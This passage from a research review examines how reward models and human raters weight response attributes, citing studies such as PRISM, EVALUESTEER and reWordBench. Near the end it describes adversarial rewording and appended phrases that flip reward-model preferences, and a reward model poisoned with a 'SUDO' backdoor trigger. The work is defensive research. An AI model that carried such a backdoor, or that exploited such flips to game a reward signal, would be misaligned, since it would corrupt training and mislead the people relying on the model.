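where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ its weight. To cut the cost, Gupta and colleagues also trained smaller Llama 2 models to imitate GPT-4, one to write the criteria and another to apply them. They report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench over earlier prompted judges.

According to the first of two theorems that support the approach, a linear reward model has a lower error when all its features are relevant than when it has the same number of features but some are unrelated to true quality. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes that CARMO's criteria are all relevant, and the main doubt is whether a language model writes relevant criteria.

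The second theorem shows that for any finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of them can predict. For example, suppose the only criterion is length, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for medium-length answers and 0 for the rest. Length then has zero correlation with the reward, and the best linear prediction is a constant. The theorem does not show that people's preferences resemble such a reward, and in this example a curved value function for length would solve the problem without any new criteria. Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and do not claim that they refute fixed criteria in practice.

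Writing new criteria for each prompt also makes stability hard to define. If one prompt gets "depth of explanation" and "logical flow" and another gets "correct dosage" and "clear warnings", they share no attributes whose relative weights could be compared. CARMO can also show the language model both responses before it writes the criteria, so the criteria may depend on the pair as well as the prompt. Answer A could then beat B on accuracy, B could beat C on depth, and C could beat A on brevity, and no single set of scores would reproduce all three verdicts.

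People can write the criteria and weights for each prompt instead. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might award five points for advice to seek emergency care and one for a clear layout. These weights are explicit, so other doctors can dispute them. The main obstacle is the labour involved. Gupta and colleagues note that even Prometheus, an open-source judge designed for custom criteria, needs someone to adapt the criteria for each new kind of evaluation.

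### Preference models with a stated context

A doctor and a patient who type the same question about a drug may want different levels of detail, but a prompt-only gate must give them the same weights. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that this ambiguity in prompts is one reason human raters sometimes agree on only about 65% of comparisons. They propose first working out the context, then predicting the preference within it.

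Let z be a possible context, such as "the user is a doctor", and let p(z | x) be its probability given the prompt. Let Δ_z be how much better response y₁ is than y₂ in that context. The overall difference Δ is the average of Δ_z over contexts. If hats mark a model's estimates,

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum measures errors in scoring responses within each context, and the second measures errors in estimating the probability of each context. Suppose a technical answer is 2 points better than a plain one for doctors and 1 point worse for patients, and that 20% of the people who send the prompt are doctors. The technical answer is then 0.4 points worse on average. A model that scores both cases perfectly but assigns a 50% probability to the user being a doctor will rate the technical answer 0.5 points better. The whole 0.9-point error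 comes from the second sum, and it reverses the preference.

If models can judge responses well within a known context, developers could spend less effort on collecting preferences and more on finding out who is asking and why. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts, so that switching the context reverses which response is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the response with nutritional facts, and a student in a business competition the one about economic effects. People who checked 100 examples agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

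| Accuracy on reversal pairs | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% (criteria), 50.0% (situations) | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after context training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

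Without a context, accuracy must be near 50% because every preference has a matching reversal. All the models improved when given a context, and they did better when the context named the criterion than when they had to infer it from a situation. The 98.5% was measured on new prompts of the same kind as the training data. On a benchmark from another team, context training raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

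An instruction could also have almost no effect on the models' ratings. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion that asked for bad answers to receive higher ratings. Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with the original labels on 86.5% of the pairs in one dataset, compared with 88.3% without added context. The context-trained model agreed on 29.3%, so it had mostly reversed its preferences, as the criterion required. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, however, its agreement under the same instruction was 51.8%, close to chance.

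Reversal pairs are also a coarse test of weighting. The contexts in the pizza example move nearly all the weight from one criterion to another, so a model can pass by detecting which criterion matters, even if it weighs the two incorrectly when both matter. The model has no explicit weights to inspect, so researchers would have to estimate them from its choices in each context.

### Learning a rater's weights from a few examples

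When a model has no description of a user, it can try to infer the user's preferences from past choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label responses as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then used a few of the labelled pairs to write a new profile. Their context-trained model predicted 52.8% of the users' other choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two pairs, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 pairs, and 80.3% with the true profile. For one user whose preferences ran against the model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4% with 32 pairs. All five users were simulated, and real people may be less consistent.

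*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a version without written profiles. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, receives several pairs labeled with one rater's choices and predicts that rater's choice on a new pair. The rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the network has to infer the weights. Its parameters stay the same, so adapting to another rater requires only different examples in the input.

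A simplified one-layer transformer provably fails to learn some raters' preferences from examples in the prompt, even with unlimited examples. The network averages the feature differences, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the choice, and then applies a fixed linear map. It fails because the average levels off as preferences get stronger. If a rater gives an attribute a weight of θ and each pair differs by one unit on that attribute alone, the average is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and only 0.96 for a weight of 4.

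Suppose a rater has a weight of 4 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, the example pairs differ on one attribute at a time, and the linear map treats both attributes alike. The network then behaves as if the ratio of the weights were about 2.1 (0.96 to 0.46) instead of 4. The rater would choose a response that is one unit more harmless and three units less helpful than the alternative, because the gain of 4 from harmlessness exceeds the loss of 3 from helpfulness. The network would predict that the rater chooses the alternative.

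Sun and colleagues add the time each choice takes, because people decide faster when they prefer one option strongly. In the standard model of such decisions, evidence for each option accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold. If z is +1 or −1 for the choice, t is the response time and v is the difference in value, then

v = ½ · E[z] / E[t].

For the same rater, the average choice divided by the average time is 8 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. This restores the ratio of 4 to 1, so a linear map can now recover the weights.

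They tested this on simulated raters and on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods.

| Accuracy for raters unlike those in training | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, simulated raters | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, simulated raters | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-2, food choices, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

For simulated raters like those in training, using response times lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% for the one-layer model and from 92.5% to 90.5% for GPT-2.

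Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new raters from binary choices is fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformers, but their proof shows only that a fixed linear map fails. Logistic regression can recover a rater's weights from binary choices between enough varied pairs if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The GPT-2 results suggest that a larger network can have the same trouble as the linear map in practice, but they do not prove that every network must. The theory for response times averages them over many people who share the same weights, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these times may be hard to collect reliably. With chatbot answers, raters would spend much of the time reading, so long answers could look like hard choices.

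### Following a stated order of priorities

A user could also tell the reward model directly which quality comes first. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models follow such an instruction. They built 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as religion and authority. They combined these with 16 style profiles, which specify whether the user prefers answers that are long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. For 24 prompts, GPT-4o wrote responses that expressed different values in different styles. They tested four LLM judges and two trained reward models on the resulting 165,888 comparisons in 11 prompting conditions.

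In some conditions, the prompt specified whether values or style had priority. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no user information to about 75% with the full profile. Values and style together helped more than either alone, particularly when the prompt also gave the correct order of priority. Accuracy was above 99% with only the relevant parts of the profile.

That last figure partly reflects the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given the relevant information. The gap of about 25 points still shows that the model has trouble using the full profile. A full profile contains around 200 statements about values, few of them relevant to a given question, so the model may be failing to find the right statement rather than weighting it wrongly. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step before choosing raised its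 accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, which fits this explanation.

The conditions without a stated priority show the weighting more clearly. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the six models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. The full profile contains far more about values than style, but the preference for style remained when Ghate and colleagues cut both to four statements. A developer who supplies both kinds of information without ranking them therefore gets a weighting that nobody deliberately set.

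A stated order is also a cruder instruction than a weight. Under "values first", the response that better matches the user's values should always be preferred, even if the difference in values is small and the difference in style is large. Each style in EVALUESTEER has only two levels, so the results can't show how much a closer match on values makes up for a worse match on style in these models.

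## Do people weigh attributes differently in different contexts?

A reward model needs weights that vary with the prompt only if people's trade-offs vary too. Much of the public evidence on this comes from PRISM, a dataset of ratings from late 2023. Crowdworkers in 35 countries first used sliders to rate how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in a language model. Each person then held up to seven conversations, which were either unguided, about the person's values or about a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

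### Weights in three kinds of conversation

The ratings that Chen and colleagues used to study response length come from PRISM and cover answers from 21 models. The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response and fitted

rating = conversation effect + Σₖ βₖxₖ + model effect + position effect + error.

The conversation effect absorbs whatever the answers to one message have in common, including the topic and how generous the participant is with points. Each coefficient βₖ therefore reflects differences between answers that one person rated for the same prompt. The features are measured in standard deviations calculated over the whole dataset, so a unit of length is the same in every kind of conversation.

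Length had the largest coefficient, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. Relevance, measured as the similarity in meaning between response and prompt, added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

The researchers then let some coefficients vary by type of conversation. On controversial topics, the coefficient for length was 1.68 points higher than in unguided conversations, the one for relevance was 1.43 lower, and the penalty for refusals was 1.18 smaller. Length also mattered more when the participant's own message was long. The weight on lists and headings showed no clear change.

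Treating the pooled coefficients as averages over the three kinds of conversation gives rough values for each kind.

| Rating points per standard deviation | Unguided | Controversial topic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.7 | −1.5 |

On these figures, one standard deviation of relevance makes up for about 0.9 standard deviations of length in an unguided conversation, but only half as much, about 0.45, on a controversial topic. Noisier ratings or a different use of the 100-point scale can't explain the drop, because either would move both weights in the same direction.

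Unmeasured attributes are a more serious alternative explanation. A longer answer about abortion may set out more sides of the argument, which one of the twelve features, a count of viewpoint phrases, would capture only in part. Refusal language may also mean different things in different contexts. On a controversial topic, it often says that an AI has no opinion, while in an unguided conversation it may mean that the model didn't do what the user asked. The evidence that the weights on text features change is therefore stronger than the evidence that people's underlying priorities do.

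*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) also compares kinds of conversation, using a logistic regression to predict which answer received the highest score. The coefficient for nuanced reasoning was 1.04 over all conversations and 0.77 in unguided ones, where people talk about whatever they like. Nuance seems to matter less in unguided conversations, but the coefficient would also shrink if people's choices there were less consistent. Showing that people weigh nuance differently relative to other attributes would require comparing the coefficients of at least one other attribute too.

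In the later turns of PRISM conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model. The weights from the opening turn predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Longer answers still scored higher, but by only 1.84 points per standard deviation of length.

PRISM's models are old, and a cap limited the length of their answers. The median response had 57 words, and about 13% stopped mid-sentence. Going from 50 words to 100 often turns a fragment into a complete answer, so the coefficient for length may not apply to current models that write several hundred words by default. The text features are also crude. For example, cautionary phrases had no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues added the comparison between kinds of conversation after writing their analysis plan, so they label it exploratory.

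### What people say matters to them

Developers could ask people for their priorities instead of estimating them from ratings. On the sliders in PRISM's survey, helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. The survey had no sliders for length, formatting or refusals. These and two other features not in the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven features designed to match survey items.

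If stated priorities guide ratings, people who consider an attribute especially important should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this in a planned analysis and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute's stated importance raised the weight on the matching text feature by 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08.

One explanation is that people don't know what drives their ratings. Another is that the text features measure the wrong thing. For example, a count of numbers and capitalised words is a poor measure of factuality. The researchers therefore replaced each text feature with an average of how other participants had judged the model that wrote the response. The effect rose to 0.93 points, compared with an average of −0.06 when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute. So people who care about factuality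 do tend to favour models that others find factual.

Averages over many raters are also less noisy than a word count, which may explain part of the gap.

Specific requests were more informative about how much weight participants gave length. Participants commented after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation in the balance between requests for shorter and longer answers. The link held in an analysis using only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities on the sliders added no detectable information. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the software that searched the comments missed roughly four in five requests. Still, a developer who wants to know how much someone values brevity should probably ask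 about it specifically.

### Stable differences that six conversations can't reveal

The rater is part of the context too. To separate lasting differences between people from changes between one conversation and the next, Chen and colleagues split each weight into three parts:

weight = β + u + v.

Here β is the pooled weight, u is the difference between a person's usual weight and β, and v is the difference between the weight in one conversation and that person's usual weight. Ratings are in units of each person's own spread, so that people who use the whole scale don't dominate. The pooled weight on length was 0.23. The table gives the standard deviations of u and v.

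| Feature | Between people | Between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |

If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven usually prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. Weights also vary between conversations, so length counts against an answer in about one conversation in six. A preference for lists seems to depend on the person, while the weight on relevance depends on the conversation. The differences between people were statistically significant for five of the twelve features after correction for multiple tests. The differences in the weight on length hardly changed when the researchers controlled for topic and prompt length, so they don't arise merely because some people tend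 to write longer prompts.

Yet the researchers could not recover individual weights. They randomly split each person's conversations into two halves, estimated the weights in each half and correlated the results. If the estimates were precise, someone with a high weight on length in one half would also have a high weight on it in the other half. The correlation averaged 0.021 across the twelve features and was 0.018 for length.

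To see whether this contradicted the earlier finding, they simulated participants whose weights differed by the estimated amounts. The simulated correlation for length was still only 0.044. Doubling the differences between participants raised it to 0.133, and removing those differences lowered it to almost zero.

The correlation is low because the estimates are noisy. Each estimate comes from half of a person's history, which is about three conversations or eleven ratings, and the rated answers differ in many ways besides length. A correlation of 0.044 means that real differences between people make up 4.4% of the variance in the estimates. Since the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.17/√0.044, or 0.8. Someone whose true weight is 0.4 could easily get an estimate of −0.4 or 1.2.

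Estimating how much people vary is easier, because it requires only one estimate from all 1,396 participants, and their individual errors largely average out. The researchers simulated 50 datasets with the fitted amount of variation in length weights, and their test detected the variation in all 50. However, this evidence depends on their statistical model. A method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero.

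A standard formula for test reliability predicts how the correlation r would grow with n times as much data:

rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The value is 0.044 for three conversations and would rise to 0.08 with six. Reaching 0.5 would take about 65 conversations, if each new one were as informative as the old ones.

Personal information did little to improve predictions, as one would expect from estimates this noisy. A model with the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of response pairs in conversations it had not seen. Adding each person's estimated weights lowered this by 0.02 percentage points, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, from written comments about length and formatting, and from a person's liking for particular models. A more flexible model with no personal information gained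 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up that recruited 530 of the same people two years later, also found that training on a person's own preferences was only marginally better than training on pooled preferences.

The preferences of Pitis and colleagues' simulated users were much easier to learn, but the same language model simulated every user by applying that user's written profile.

### Reddit communities and their attention weights

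Online communities provide far more data than one person can. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net upvotes, and tested them on 45 communities. Nine of the study's 19 attributes concern style, such as formality, sarcasm and verbosity. The other ten are values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition.

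The comments had no labels for these attributes, so the researchers had Llama 3 405B rewrite them at five levels of one attribute at a time, with instructions to keep the meaning and everything else the same. They then trained a small language model for each attribute to recognise which of two rewrites had more of it. Each model was right on at least 98.4% of new rewrites. But the same Llama model wrote those rewrites too, and its rewrites don't always isolate one attribute. In the published example, the most and least supportive versions are both more than twice as long as the neutral one.

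The preference model combines the predictors' internal vectors hᵢ with a vector h for the post and comment:

score = w · ( h + γ Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ ) + b.

A small network calculates the attention weights αᵢ from h and the hᵢ. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Their averages for each community look sensible. Verbosity and stimulation rank highest in r/AskHistorians, where users expect thorough answers. Sarcasm and directness rank highest in r/MaliciousCompliance, which collects stories of people following orders to the letter out of spite.

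Each attention weight αᵢ is only one vector's share in a sum, not an attribute weight in the sense of an exchange rate. The vector contributes γαᵢ(w · hᵢ) to the score, which can be positive or negative. If γ is 0.5 and the attention weight on sarcasm is 0.3, the sarcasm vector adds 0.3 points when w · hᵢ is 2 and subtracts 0.3 when it is −2.

The weights αᵢ also depend on the comment, so two comments on the same post can get different weights. They don't reflect any information about sarcasm that the model gets from h. There can be a lot of this information, because training dropped the attribute vectors increasingly often, up to 80% of the time, so that the finished model could work without them.

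Researchers could use the rewrites to measure the exchange rate between two attributes. Suppose that making a comment one level more verbose raises its score by 0.3 in r/AskHistorians, and making it one level more direct lowers the score by 0.1. One added level of verbosity would then offset three added levels of directness. Repeating the measurement with the same comments in another community would test whether that rate is stable.

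Li and colleagues checked their attention weights against human judgements. Comment length had a correlation of 0.12 with votes in r/AskHistorians, where the model gave verbosity a high weight, and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs, where the weight was low. Four annotators also compared 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments for each of three other attributes. The correlations were 0.10 for stimulation, which had a high attention weight, and −0.04 and −0.06 for security and power, which had low ones. These are in the predicted order, but with 100 pairs the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so none of the three differs clearly from zero.

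Attributes helped prediction only slightly. The full model was right on 84.9% of pairs, compared with 83.7% for a version without attributes and 57.9% for GPT-4o, which had no training on the votes. On comments from January 2023, just after the training data ended, the full model's accuracy fell to 69.3%. Community norms rarely change that fast, so the model had probably learned many patterns specific to the earlier posts.

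### Comparing topics and datasets

Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two models' answers on many topics. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 of these votes. They grouped the 4,469 distinct reasons into categories, 21 of which covered over 89% of the reasons. Clarity was a suggested reason for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%.

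The mix of reasons varied with the topic. For computer science, the main reasons were accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and humour hardly appeared. For the arts and humanities, engagement, originality and humour were more common. The same category could also mean different things across topics, since conciseness in computer science often meant compact code.

How often a reason occurs is different from how much weight it has. If two programming answers are equally humourless, humour can't explain a vote between them, however much the user enjoys jokes. The reasons are also GPT-4o's guesses. In a check, 50 people saw the same pairs and picked GPT-4o's reason as an explanation over 70% of the time, but they were also guessing why someone else had voted that way.

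LLM judges that replace people can also misjudge what people prefer in a given context. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's preferences with votes on Reddit's r/askacademia. Reddit voters tended to prefer shorter and more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal ones. This is also a rare case where people's length preference was the opposite of the one in PRISM.

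People may weigh attributes more simply than a language model does, but the evidence is slight. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimated how reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, weigh a paper's presentation. Reviewers' overall judgement rose in nearly a straight line with the presentation score, whether the scores for soundness and contribution were both 2 or both 3. GPT's judgement rose less and less steeply when those scores were both 2, and more and more steeply when they were both 3. The researchers consider this case study too limited for firm conclusions.

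In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven feedback datasets without choosing the attributes in advance. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data with a few active features at a time, on the differences between paired responses. They used a language model to describe each feature, then used logistic regression, with length held constant, to estimate how the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred.

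| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Refuses the user's request | LMArena | −31 |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Witty joke instead of advice | Reddit | +3 |
| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |

Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) voted heavily against refusals, while raters for HH-RLHF favoured refusing dangerous requests. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, which raters for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains one reward model on opposing preferences.

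Some of the conflict over refusals may come from differences in the requests. The HH-RLHF feature concerns violent and illegal requests, while LMArena users may often have seen models refuse harmless ones. One person could consistently dislike both unsafe answers and needless refusals. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because Movva and colleagues found that the votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in LMArena improved a model's safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

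The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and responses, so a reversal between them can't be attributed to any one of these. The choice of responses alone affects which preferences a dataset can reveal. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and differed more in content, such as whether they stressed sustainability.

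### What one model learns from raters who disagree

A single reward model usually learns from all these people's feedback without any information about who they are. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data, such as which criterion a rater had in mind. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

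The two answers from the first example, plus a refusal as answer C, illustrate this. Suppose 60% of raters weight helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, and the other 40% use 0.4 and 0.6. Each rater always picks the answer with the higher reward.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 60% |
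| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 70% |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and A also has the higher average reward (0.690 to 0.684). But B wins the Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the refusal, while 40% of raters prefer the refusal to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each pair also ranks B first. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. Without the refusal in the data, A would come first, so the ranking of two answers can depend on a third that nobody ranks first.

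If the model's score is a weighted sum of the two attributes, its weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.48 for harmlessness. No rater has these weights, and they also differ from the average of the raters' weights, which is 0.58 and 0.42. Suppose these data are about maths, and the raters of medical questions come from the two groups in the opposite proportions. The same calculation for medicine gives 0.44 and 0.56. An analyst would see a shift towards harmlessness, although every rater applied the same weights to both topics. A test of stability therefore needs the same raters in each context, or at least the same mix of them.

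The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C, the refusal, to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%. A would then win with 60%, as those raters wanted.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes to make such disagreements visible with reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that some raters love and others consider dangerous would get a wide range, even if its average score were high. In experiments with chatbots, this approach detected hidden context in the data and made the trained models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

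## Do trained reward models keep the same weighting when wording, framing or test set changes?

A trained reward model has fixed parameters and gives the same input the same score every time, so any change in its weighting must come from the prompt or the responses. With human raters, the weighting can also change because they get tired or because different people rate maths and medicine. Researchers have looked for changes in reward models by rewording or reversing test questions and by editing answers, but most of these tests measure something other than weights.

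### Lower accuracy, flipped preferences and changed exchange rates

In these tests, a reward model may pick the better response less often, reverse its preference between two particular responses, or trade one attribute against another at a different rate. These results are easy to confuse, but only the last shows that the weights are unstable.

A reward model's preference can flip while its weights stay the same. In the first example, answer A scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and answer B scored 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by 0.75 to 0.66. If someone rewords A without changing its meaning and the scorer now gives it 0.75 for helpfulness, A's reward falls to 0.645 and B wins. One unit of harmlessness is still worth 0.43 units of helpfulness, so the error is in the helpfulness score.

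The exchange rate can also change without changing which response wins. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, A still wins, by 0.70 to 0.68, but one unit of harmlessness is now worth 0.67 units of helpfulness. A benchmark containing only this pair would show no difference.

Accuracy can hide flips too. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and rewording makes it wrong on ten of those and right on ten of the other 20. Its accuracy is still 80%, although it has reversed a fifth of its preferences.

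### Rewording a benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were stranger, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text, or the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of a faulty one. They tested ten leading reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. All of them lost accuracy and did worse than chance on some of the harsher changes. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that scored highest on the original benchmark lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

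Wu and colleagues exposed a flaw in RewardBench by swapping the answer formats in its maths pairs. In every original pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". After the swap, accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%.

The swap gives a rough idea of how much the format counts. Let C be the advantage that the correct solution gets from its content, and F the advantage that a response gets from the boxed format, both in log-odds. If all the pairs are alike,

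C + F = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 with the original formats, and

C − F = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0 after the swap.

C is then about 2 and F about 1, so the box counts half as much as correctness. The same two weights produce both accuracy figures. Accuracy falls because the box has moved to the wrong answer, and the relative weight of content and format need not have changed.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models on the HelpSteer2 ratings and added up the five attribute scores using the published weights for NVIDIA's 70B model. Rewording lowered the standard model's accuracy by 9 to 21 percentage points. The weights were the same for every prompt, so the errors must have come from the attribute scores.

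| RewardBench category | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Paraphrase-trained model, original text | Paraphrase-trained model, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model had an extra term in its loss:

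( R(x, y) − s )² + α ( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) )².

Here s is the human rating, y′ is a paraphrase of response y, and α was 10. The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Adding this term roughly halved the loss of accuracy in both chat categories, and it also helped with changes very unlike paraphrases. But the model did worse on the original text in every category. On safety it also did worse on the altered text, perhaps because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety.

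Paraphrases alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 7 points in three categories and by 12 points on safety, which is less than the figures in the table suggest.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare three ways of training reward models on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Such comparisons, like the tests of SMORM on unfamiliar prompts, can identify a more robust training method, but they don't estimate the weight of any attribute.

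### Searching for a flip

An average over a benchmark doesn't reveal how easily someone could reverse a particular preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, addresses this directly. Suppose people prefer response y₁ to y₂, and still prefer it after a change that keeps the substance of both. The reward model R is unstable on this pair if at least one such change gives

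R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) but R(x′, y₁′) < R(x′, y₂′),

where the primes mark the altered text. A single successful change is enough, however many others leave the preference alone.

The researchers tried three kinds of change. First, they calculated which five tokens (words or parts of words) in each response most affected the score, and had GPT-4o reword those parts. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the preference flipped. Second, they added a warning to the end of the better response that it might be harmful, and a claim to the end of the worse one that it was helpful and safe. Third, they inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt to test for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants by tampering with the training data.

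They used four reward models: two recent ones from the developer Skywork, the safety-trained Beaver, and one that another team had deliberately trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The test pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models.

| Preferences flipped, out of those initially correct | Rewording, HH-RLHF | Added phrases, HH-RLHF | Rewording, TruthfulQA | Added phrases, TruthfulQA |
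|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned 7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

These rates measure how often a deliberate search flips a preference. Ordinary rewording would flip far fewer, because it isn't aimed at the model's weak points. The TruthfulQA figures also cover an unusual set of pairs. Before any change, the Skywork models were right on only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs and Beaver on 14.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the pairs they got right, the two answers may have had such close scores that almost any edit could reverse the preference.

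Some edits may also have changed something that matters. In one published example, a serious reply to someone who drinks to relax became a chatty one that opened with "Wow". A rater could reasonably like it less. A reader who knows nothing about the subject might also trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that the answer is misleading. In these cases an attribute of the response has changed, so a flip is weak evidence about the weights.

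The backdoor avoids this problem because it leaves both responses unchanged. In the poisoned model, the trigger "SUDO" flipped 92.5% of the correct preferences on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. These flips don't show whether the ratios between the attribute weights changed, because multiplying every weight by −1 would reverse all preferences and keep the ratios the same. A stability test should therefore check the signs of the weights as well as their ratios.

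### Are particular features to blame?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the flips to "unstable features", internal signals that help predict preferences in the training data but change when the wording changes. To find them, the researchers passed the reward model's twelfth-layer activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as unstable if the difference in its value between the two responses changed a lot, on average, when the text changed.

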